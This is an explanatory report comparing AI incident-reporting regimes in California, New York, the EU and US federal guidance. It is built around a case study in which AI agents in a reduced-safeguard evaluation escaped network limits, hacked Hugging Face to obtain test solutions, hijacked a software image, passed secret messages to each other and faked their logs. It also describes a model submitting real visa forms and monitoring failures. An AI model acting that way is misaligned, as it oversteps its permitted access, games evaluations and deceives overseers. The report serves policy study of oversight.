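# How regulators collect and share safety information across AI developers

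## What safety information AI developers hold, and why little of it is shared

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In building and testing these models, they learn how the models misbehave, what they can do, and which safeguards fail. Other developers and governments need this information. California and the European Union require frontier developers to report some serious incidents to a public authority, and the largest companies exchange certain findings under a voluntary agreement among themselves. Most other safety information stays inside the company that holds it. Zaheed Kara's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief from the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that current rules do not reliably lead companies to report incidents, outsiders to investigate them, or the industry to learn from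 them.

To close this gap, a regulator has to collect safety information from a company and then share it with that company's rivals. These two tasks conflict, because the more widely the regulator shares the information, the more the company may lose by supplying it.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that work through long tasks by running software themselves) broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards so that the scores would show the models' full ability. It had also meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got round that restriction, searched for the test's solutions, and ended up at Hugging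 Face as a likely place to find them. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, most of it between 11 and 13 July. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, with a smaller part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

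Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, it described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish. It had told law enforcement, and it did not know which model was behind the attack. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's own monitoring tools flagged odd activity in its research systems. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. When they contacted Hugging Face, it said it had already replaced two of the credentials. On 21 July OpenAI said publicly that the activity in its systems and the intrusion at Hugging Face, which the two companies had been investigating separately, were part of the same event.

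In that first post, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is accurate about the alert of 19 July but omits earlier events. According to the August report, an internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission as early as late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They made repairs and let the tests resume on 7 July, but by 8 July agents were on the internet again. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time what the agents' messages to one another meant.

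The public learned of those earlier signals only in August. Hugging Face had published a long technical timeline in late July, and OpenAI had added updates on 28 and 29 July. OpenAI then gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and released its full report three weeks later, on the same day that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 24 July that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, had used X to ask OpenAI for a detailed transcript, more than a week after the break-in. He wanted to know whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking or whether its subagents had drifted from its aims. Redwood's chief scientist also posted a list of thirteen points to explore.

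### What sits inside a developer

The case includes examples of nearly every kind of safety knowledge a developer holds. The break-in was an incident, and there was also a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Starting on 9 July, agents worked to replace a trusted software image in one of OpenAI's internal stores with one they controlled, and they succeeded. If OpenAI's test system had then started a fresh copy of the replacement image, it could have run the agents' code automatically, but OpenAI found no evidence that the code ever ran.

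Evaluation results are a third kind of safety information, and the useful ones are often dull. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. It seems that the agents that went looking elsewhere were stuck on tasks that may have no solution. Any company that runs the same test could act on these figures immediately.

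During the same weeks, OpenAI concluded that its models could find and exploit unknown flaws in a real company's systems without seeing the source code, which is a dangerous capability. A safeguard also failed, because the repair in early July closed one route but left others open.

Information about which safeguards work is just as useful, but harder to take on trust. OpenAI later reran ExploitGym using the standing instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product, instead of the lighter set-up it uses for research models. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall to under 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI has also since installed monitoring that reads the reasoning text a model produces as it works. It reports that this monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.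 Both findings come from the company whose safeguards are in question, and it improved its monitors already knowing what had happened.

Jailbreaks have the least public documentation. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards, such as a fictional framing that gets it to write attack code it would otherwise refuse to write. Large developers exchange jailbreaks privately. That knowledge could have helped Hugging Face in July, when it wrote its first disclosure and could not tell whether its attacker was using a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

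Even a skilled victim of an attack cannot see much of this information from outside. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. But Hugging Face had no way of seeing the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI could read. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that most of the agents already had the answer, but continued because they had read the test's published paper and code and inferred that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

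Another developer could use much of this information, mostly without knowing how the agents got out. It could look for shared internal services that its supposedly isolated tests can reach. It could set aside test tasks that no model has solved, or at least watch them more closely, and treat messages between agents in separate runs as an alarm. It could also copy a rule OpenAI has since adopted for its responders, who should now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, but their guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. It then used an open-weight model on its own machines, and advises other defenders to have one ready beforehand.

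### Why the knowledge stays there

The standard explanation for why AI developers share little safety information is that the company that shares it suffers the drawbacks, above all bad publicity, while everyone who reads it benefits. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) observed that a developer therefore has a reason to report its successes and keep quiet about its incidents, defined as undesired or unexpected behaviour that causes or could cause harm.

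An example with invented numbers shows why goodwill alone does not fix this. Suppose six companies each hold one lesson. A company that discloses its lesson loses 5, and each of the other five gains 2. If all six disclose, each loses 5 and gains 10, so each comes out 5 ahead. But a company that stays silent while the others disclose gains 10 and loses nothing, and a company that discloses alone loses 5. Each company does better by staying silent whatever the others do, so all six stay silent and gain nothing. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, called this "a classic collective action problem" and added that it is most severe when a company cannot trust its competitors to share similar incidents.

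Both papers suggested that developers share incidents through a third party. Brundage and colleagues proposed a trusted, neutral one that would work with each developer under a non-disclosure agreement, collect private reports and remove anything that identified the source. A second organisation could run the database, and dedicated researchers would look for patterns in it. They acknowledged that the scheme could show that a company had reported some incidents, but that showing it had reported all of them would require further mechanisms. Avin and colleagues thought governments might make sharing compulsory, and saw anonymous disclosure to a third party as a way to encourage it until then. Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger, who co-wrote both papers, worked at OpenAI when the second appeared.

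<br>

AI incident collections have relied mostly on public information. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, had begun an AI Incident Database by 2020, with a pilot built from public sources, and Avin and colleagues described it a year later as also taking reports from developers. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of such collections, found that the database and its main counterpart held hundreds of incidents, drawn primarily from news and trade media. Journalists can report public failures, such as a chatbot insulting a customer, but nobody outside OpenAI could have reported the alert of 27 June. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in the same month as the Hugging Face incident, still lists a dedicated sharing body for frontier AI as something that should be set up.

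The collective-action account fits this history well, but it fits the details of July 2026 less well. By OpenAI's account, the people who would have decided whether to share the May and June signals with its rivals had not understood them, so the company never made a deliberate choice to withhold them. Incentives may still affect how hard a company looks for such signals. OpenAI did share some information. On 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face made the break-in public, it told JFrog, the maker of the internal service, about the flaw the agents had used to take control of that service. Willison (2026), a blogger who followed the case, noted that JFrog's release notes later credited OpenAI with eight separate vulnerabilities. There is an established custom for whom to tell about software flaws and how, but there was no comparable place to report that agents in separate tests had begun leaving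 each other notes.

OpenAI's quick admission on 21 July is weak evidence of its willingness to disclose. By then Hugging Face had gone public, called in law enforcement, and found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. It is unknown what OpenAI would have done if Hugging Face had not noticed the agents.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its issue brief of 12 May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse.

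| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
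| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

The July incident involved response, reporting and sharing. In response, Hugging Face closed the hole and OpenAI shut down its tests. OpenAI reported the incident to the EU authorities, while California officials said it fell below their state's threshold. The technical report of 26 August was a form of sharing, because it was addressed to the whole industry.

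Regulators can use the Forum's distinction between reporting incidents to an authority and sharing findings among developers as it stands. Notifying an authority of one event does not by itself teach anyone anything, and engineers sharing findings with each other does not alert a government to a serious incident that week. The Forum's recommendations need more care, because it speaks for companies that would have to report. It wants a narrow definition of a reportable incident and holds that near misses and other early signals generally belong in voluntary channels. It also warns that companies will limit what they say in a sharing forum if taking part can trigger a reporting duty. That warning is plausible on the reasoning about costs that Brundage and colleagues set out, but a company that simply preferred fewer duties would also make it. Kara instead recommends mandatory reporting of near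 misses.

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. The agreement changes the calculation in the six-company example, because each member has some assurance that the others will contribute too. The Forum calls the first year's results promising and credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms, but it does not describe any. Thinking Machines, where Schulman works, is not a member. A voluntary channel also could have done little with the signals of May and June, because a company cannot volunteer information that its own leaders have not recognised.

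### From event to changed practice

An incident at one company makes another company safer only if seven steps happen in turn: the event, its detection, a report, a check of that report, de-identification (removing or blurring whatever shows whom it concerns), release to others, and a change in what somebody does. The process can fail at any step. In the Hugging Face case it nearly failed at detection, because the event was visible to OpenAI in June and OpenAI let the run continue. OpenAI later explained in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the matter mainly as a security breach, then came to see it as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A report form that allowed only one type of incident would therefore have recorded the wrong type for weeks.

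OpenAI de-identified one company even in this very public case. Its technical report names Hugging Face, JFrog and Modal, a cloud company, but calls another firm whose service the agents misused "Organization 1". Readers can learn the same lesson without knowing the firm's name. It would be much harder to hide OpenAI's identity, because so few companies run tests on that scale.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported on 18 November that OpenAI now monitors its models across most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools. OpenAI had every reason to change its practice because the incident was its own. A reporting scheme has to bring about the same change at companies that weren't involved, and it can't begin until someone decides which events should be reported.

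## Deciding which events must be reported, and how fast

Lawmakers who want incident reports must decide who reports, which events count, when the reporting period starts, how long it lasts and what the report contains. California made these choices in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and a Code of Practice gives the details for companies that sign it. The US federal government has published voluntary guidance and has demanded that companies disclose incidents immediately, but Congress has passed no reporting law.

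### Who has to report

California and New York both define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to a National Law Review guide to RAISE, New York's law, the state counts later fine-tuning toward the computing total, and the law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York opened a portal on 10 November, where large developers must register before the law takes effect. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and also requires independent audits.

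Every frontier developer in the two states has to report, but only large ones face civil penalties for failing to. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the clause quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the research organisation METR (Kodama and Chen, 2026). New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A start-up that trained a very large model with investors' money, before it had much revenue, would have to report but would face no fine under these clauses if it didn't.

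The EU sets its computing threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, for models deployed in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show that it complies with the Act in another adequate way. Enforcement began in August 2026, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

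A computing threshold lets a company tell from its own records whether the law applies, long before anything goes wrong. But it covers the firms that train models and not those that run them, so a small firm that builds an agent on someone else's model has no reporting duty in either state, even if its agent causes the incident. In California, the model's developer must report a critical safety incident involving its model once it discovers it, but that discovery may depend on a customer telling it. The Code addresses this by having signatories tell customers and users how to report. Both states also accept reports from the public. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives that state's reports, takes them through the portal described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

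### Which events count

Under SB 53, any one of these is a critical safety incident:

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that hold what it learned in training), changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophic harm:** harm results from a catastrophic risk that has come about.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
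- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to bring out such deception does not count.

A bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the enacted text also counts serious injuries towards the 50. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) also lists exclusions, including information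 that was already public in similar form and lawful activity by the federal government.

Only the deception clause applies before anyone has been harmed, and it requires a difficult judgement. An engineer who finds that a model has hidden something from its monitor must decide whether this makes a disaster on that scale materially more likely.

New York's law sets a shorter deadline than California's and requires more detailed safety frameworks, but Kodama and Chen call it "otherwise quite similar". The National Law Review's guide says that a malfunction, a complaint or a wrong answer does not automatically qualify as a reportable event, and advises companies to record why they concluded that an event fell outside the definition.

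The AI Act also defines serious incidents by the harm done: deaths, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, whether or not anybody is hurt. This addition accounts for most of the practical difference between Europe and California.

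### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face incident

At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, who oversees homeland security at Cal OES, said that OpenAI's hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. His answer mostly follows from the definition. Nobody died or suffered physical injury, so the clauses on weights and loss of control did not apply. The agents took credentials and four private code repositories, which falls far short of $1 billion in damage.

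The deception clause is harder to dismiss. Mission Local cites METR's finding that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to deceive whoever was monitoring them. The exclusion for tests does not clearly apply, because ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not to bring out deception. The remaining question is whether the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. An official could reasonably answer that agents looking for the solutions to a test posed little risk of killing 50 people. But the definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without human oversight, and this was one. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings, so he may not have considered the faked logs.

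Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the law is too narrow and that California should have kept to his original draft, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI opposed SB 53 but now wants to extend it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposal would make developers monitor models in training or evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

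The proposal would cover the attack on Hugging Face, and the word "could" might extend it to failed attempts. But it mainly imposes a duty to monitor, and it applies only to conduct that threatens outsiders. It might not cover what happened in early July, when the agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's internal services, because that did not necessarily threaten a third party's confidential information. That incident was one of the warnings that could have prevented the larger attack.

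### Training, testing and internal use

A rule that applied only to products on the market would have missed the unreleased research model behind most of the July attack.

SB 53 does not have this gap, because developers must report incidents involving any of their frontier models, released or not. Every three months, large developers also send Cal OES a summary of how they assess the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. New York asks for the same summary within 30 days of the end of each quarter. These summaries could give a regulator early warning, but they contain assessments of risk, so a company could write one without describing any events.

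EU law is less clear. As Kodama and Chen quote it, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Read literally, this might exclude OpenAI's research model but include GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI reported the incident to the EU anyway. An attack involving only an unreleased model would be a better test of the definition. Legislators writing a new law could avoid this ambiguity by stating that it covers training, evaluation and internal use.

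### When the clock starts and how long it runs

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm |

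Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when a developer learns that an incident could soon kill or badly injure someone. This notice goes to a body that can act on it, such as the police. In New York, the developer must still file the 72-hour report, according to Infobae.

The EU gives a company longer to report a death than a power cut. This is probably because a disruption may still be spreading while the authorities wait for a report, whereas it can take time to establish that a model contributed to a death.

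When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. In July 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew what had happened. Even a one-hour deadline would barely have shortened the delay, because all of these deadlines start from something the company knows.

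The July attack also raises the question of whose knowledge starts the reporting clock. OpenAI's responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run on 27 June, but its investigators did not connect the agents to Hugging Face until 20 July. If a law had covered the agents' behaviour from the start, a 72-hour deadline counted from 27 June would have expired on 30 June, eleven days before the main attack. A deadline counted from 20 July would have expired on 23 July, two days after OpenAI told the public.

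New York's wording favours the earlier date, because a company can't delay the start of the reporting period simply by putting off its conclusion. It still leaves open what an on-call engineer has to understand before the company holds a reasonable belief. The National Law Review's guide recommends recording when staff learned the relevant facts, who assessed them and when they decided whether to report. Those records would also let a regulator check the company's account of when the reporting period began.

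Short deadlines can make reports less accurate, because the first account of an incident is often wrong. OpenAI took weeks to stop treating the July attack as mainly a security breach. New York therefore lets companies amend their reports. The Code goes further and expects an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days of its resolution. This seems the better design, because the authority learns of the incident early and the company doesn't have to present a guess as a finding.

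### What the report must contain

California asks only for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. That may be enough for an official to decide whether to follow up, but another developer would not learn from it what to fix.

The Code calls for an analysis of the root cause, the chain of events, any patterns the company found while monitoring the model after release, and the corrective measures it took or recommends. A company can't produce most of this in two days, which is another reason to let companies report in stages. Signatories must also keep their documentation for at least five years.

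Companies need to start collecting evidence before anyone writes a report, because if they delete a test's logs when the test ends, nobody can reconstruct what the agents did. The federal guidance covers this more fully than any of the three laws.

### The federal definitions

On 16 October 2026, the US technical standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary "key practices" for companies that train and test AI agents. The practices use the administration's term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying the practices mainly target unreleased agents running with reduced safeguards, which were the conditions at OpenAI in July.

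The guidance defines an SI control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Neither definition requires injury, and Hoefer notes that a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

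According to a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review, an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas a control incident originates in the AI system and the damage need not involve hacking. The guidance's examples are unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised messages to outsiders. In another case that came to light that month, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that, submitting 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. None led to injury, and the department said that nobody had compromised its systems, so a law that covered only harm or hacking would probably miss the episode.

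For each incident, the guidance advises companies to preserve model weights, saved stages of training, logs and records of the actions their controls blocked. It also advises them to give victims timelines and transcripts, and to meet any legal reporting duties. After that, they can voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses, explaining what the agent broke into and why it acted as it did.

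"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. This excludes harm caused mainly by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document for an agent to read and follow. Hoefer defends the distinction, since a tricked agent and an agent that departs from its task unprompted are different problems. They probably need different fixes in training.

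But the exclusion leaves out failures that other developers need to know about. Suppose an agent with access to a company's bank account sends money to a stranger. The same payment limit was missing whether the agent was following instructions on a hostile web page or acting on its own. The company may also need weeks to learn which happened, and until then it wouldn't know which kind of report to make. The definition is also unclear about agents that instruct each other. In the July attack, about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined in, many perhaps because of what other agents had posted there. A better rule would count any significant breach of the operator's limits and put the suspected cause in a field that the company could correct later.

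The exclusion does little harm while reporting is voluntary, and ordinary cybersecurity rules may cover some of the excluded cases. It could do more harm later, because lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. The definitions could also take effect more directly through California's SB 53, which lets Cal OES designate federal guidance whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter (text on Counsel Stack). The key practices cover more events than SB 53 does, but a voluntary report with no deadline is unlikely to meet that test.

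### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, on 4 October. Five days later, after Anthropic had disclosed the visa applications, the force said that AI companies must disclose and remedy incidents involving their models. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, cites an Axios report that the force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The force's statement included no penalty or means of enforcement.

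The demand does not appear to be legally binding. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian daily Delo, points out that no federal law or rule requires AI developers to report safety incidents, that bills to require this have stalled in Congress, and that the force is not a regulator. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September sets no reporting deadlines. The clearest indication that the demand is not binding came from the force's chairman, Jay Clayton, on 17 October, more than a week after it was made. According to MeriTalk, he cited the visa case as a reason the force was considering mandatory reporting.

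Companies still have reasons to comply. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that vice chair Scott Kupor pointed to existing product-liability law as a way to hold developers accountable. But that law concerns the harm a product does, so a company that reported promptly could still face a claim.

Work since then has been slow and has moved partly towards incentives. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120 days end in mid-February 2027. The force gave Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, the job of building an early-warning system for breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, but did not discuss new laws or rules. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that Michael described progress on national reporting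 standards at a meeting on 12 November.

The same meeting produced a recommendation to relax legal liability temporarily, but accounts differ on whom it would help. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, describes a 12-month limit on liability meant to get AI companies to report. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences AI attacks have overwhelmed. This second version would help a company in Hugging Face's position but not one in OpenAI's. AI companies met officials again in early December. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* lists dates for appointing auditors and for convening an oversight committee, which is due by 31 January 2027.

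### Three events under each rule

The table applies each rule to the Hugging Face incident and to two invented events. In one, an outside hacker copies a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt. In the other, an agent tries to get past its network restrictions during a test, and a monitor shuts it down before it succeeds. The New York answers assume that RAISE had been in force and that its definition follows California's.

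| Rule | Hugging Face incident | Theft of weights, no injury | Attempt stopped by a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No report, according to Cal OES; the deception clause is arguable | No report, because the weights clause requires death or bodily injury | No report, unless the agent deceived its developer in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk |
| New York, RAISE | Probably the same as California | Probably no report | Probably no report |
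| EU Code of Practice | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days | No separate report |
| Federal key practices | Control incident; voluntary report | Cybersecurity incident, not a control incident | Control near miss; voluntary report |
| Super Intelligence Force | Immediate disclosure demanded, with no stated penalty | Within the planned system for breaches and hacks | Unclear |

Most surprisingly, California's clause requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights only after the theft has led to death or bodily injury, when a warning is much less useful. A thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards and run it anywhere, and the developer can't take it back.

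The last column depends on when the monitor acts. If the agent had got through one barrier before the monitor stopped it at the next, it would already have compromised a control, and the event would count as an incident under the federal definition. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's agents probably caused a separate control incident in July when they replaced a trusted software image.

### How low to set the threshold

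GovAI's brief by Kara recommends mandatory reporting of near misses. The main reason, which Hoefer gives, is that a collection of near misses can reveal recurring problems that a single accident would not. Near misses are also more common than accidents, so regulators who wait for deaths may have almost nothing to learn from until serious harm has occurred.

California's aims support a lower reporting threshold than the one it chose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, and says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A law with that purpose should at least have required a report on the Hugging Face incident.

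One argument for the narrow definition that the Frontier Model Forum prefers is that a broader one could flood regulators with reports of harmless events. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agent tasks a day and its monitor flags one in a thousand. That makes 100 alerts a day, or 36,500 a year. If 1% are real near misses, the regulator would want 365 reports, but a cautious legal department might send all 36,500. These numbers are invented, but people who run alarm systems know the problem well. A low threshold can also produce premature reports, because a company that fears a fine will file before it understands what happened.

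The Forum's warning that reporting duties will make companies share less with each other is harder to assess, because California's law is less than a year old, too new to show such an effect. But the record from 2026 doesn't strongly support relying on voluntary disclosure. CNA notes that AI companies often disclosed breakouts by their agents weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

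Much of the disagreement comes from treating every report alike. The noise argument is strong against a rule that requires a separate 72-hour report for each blocked attempt, but weak against one that requires prompt reports when an agent gets past a control or someone steals the weights, and a quarterly count of blocked attempts with a few described in detail. California already collects quarterly summaries of internal risk, and New York will once its law takes effect, so the count could go in those summaries. Regulators would have to interpret it carefully, because a company with better monitors will catch more attempts and could look more dangerous than a rival that doesn't monitor.

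## Choosing who receives the reports

What a company puts in an incident report depends on who will read it. If the reader can fine the company, lawyers will review the draft first and may remove any speculation about causes, which could be the most useful part for another developer. A reader with no power to punish may get the speculation too, but usually can't require the company to report. Legislators can have reports sent to a regulator that can impose fines, a public body without enforcement powers, an industry body or an independent non-profit, and can choose different recipients for different reports.

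### Learning and accountability

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked at how older industries made this choice. They started with 22 safety-critical industries and kept nine with well-documented reporting systems in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They sorted the systems along seven dimensions:

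- the goal, which is either learning from incidents or holding someone accountable for them
- who submits reports and who receives them
- whether the incidents concern safety, rights or security
- how far the risk has developed, from a hazard to a near miss to actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether the reporter's identity is open, confidential or anonymous
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, auditing the company or taking regulatory action

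Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. A regulator that asks companies to volunteer their mistakes will hear little if it also fines them for those mistakes. Anonymity encourages people to report, but an investigator can't go back to an anonymous reporter with questions. They therefore suggest that a government with both goals may need two systems.

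This finding describes what industries have built, and nobody has tested the alternatives side by side. Reports to an enforcer can also improve safety. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari, which found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% under laws that make companies report data breaches to a state's attorney general. The laws may have made companies more careful.

### What each recipient can get

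| Recipient | What it can compel | What developers are likely to tell it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator that can fine | Reports, records and often testimony | What the law requires, after legal review | Companies read the definitions narrowly and write less down |
| Public body without enforcement powers | Often nothing, but a law can give it access to evidence | Near misses and suspected causes, if they trust its protections | Too few companies take part |
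| Industry body | Whatever its members have agreed to provide | Technical detail, if other members provide it too | It protects its members or shuts out their rivals |
| Independent non-profit | Nothing beyond the access a company has granted | What the company chooses to show | It loses access, or an enforcer demands its records |

Companies that fear a regulator may withhold or obscure safety information. Wei and Heim describe how, when US rules left it unclear which documents about safety defects car manufacturers had to hand over, some denied that the defects existed or answered in misleading language. One later recalled its vehicles for the same fault. In another of their examples, state laws exempted thefts of encrypted data from breach reporting, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Companies that expect a lawsuit may also keep fewer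 records, which leaves less to learn from. Regulators themselves may avoid asking for reports that would make their supervision look poor.

According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several leading AI companies and will probably compel documents and executives' testimony. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which demanded in October that companies disclose incidents. A company deciding what to tell the force therefore has to consider that Ferguson may read it while his agency is investigating AI companies.

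A public body can have the power to demand evidence without the power to punish. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, can issue subpoenas but can't fine an airline or ground its aircraft. Wei and Heim note that companies are more willing to take part in its investigations because they get access to the findings. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give a government agency similar access to AI developers' information. A developer would notify the agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could then obtain enough information to investigate. Such an agency could demand the logs of an attack like the one on Hugging Face without deciding anyone's penalty. But if a regulator could simply ask for the agency's files, developers would have little reason to be more open with the agency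 than with the regulator.

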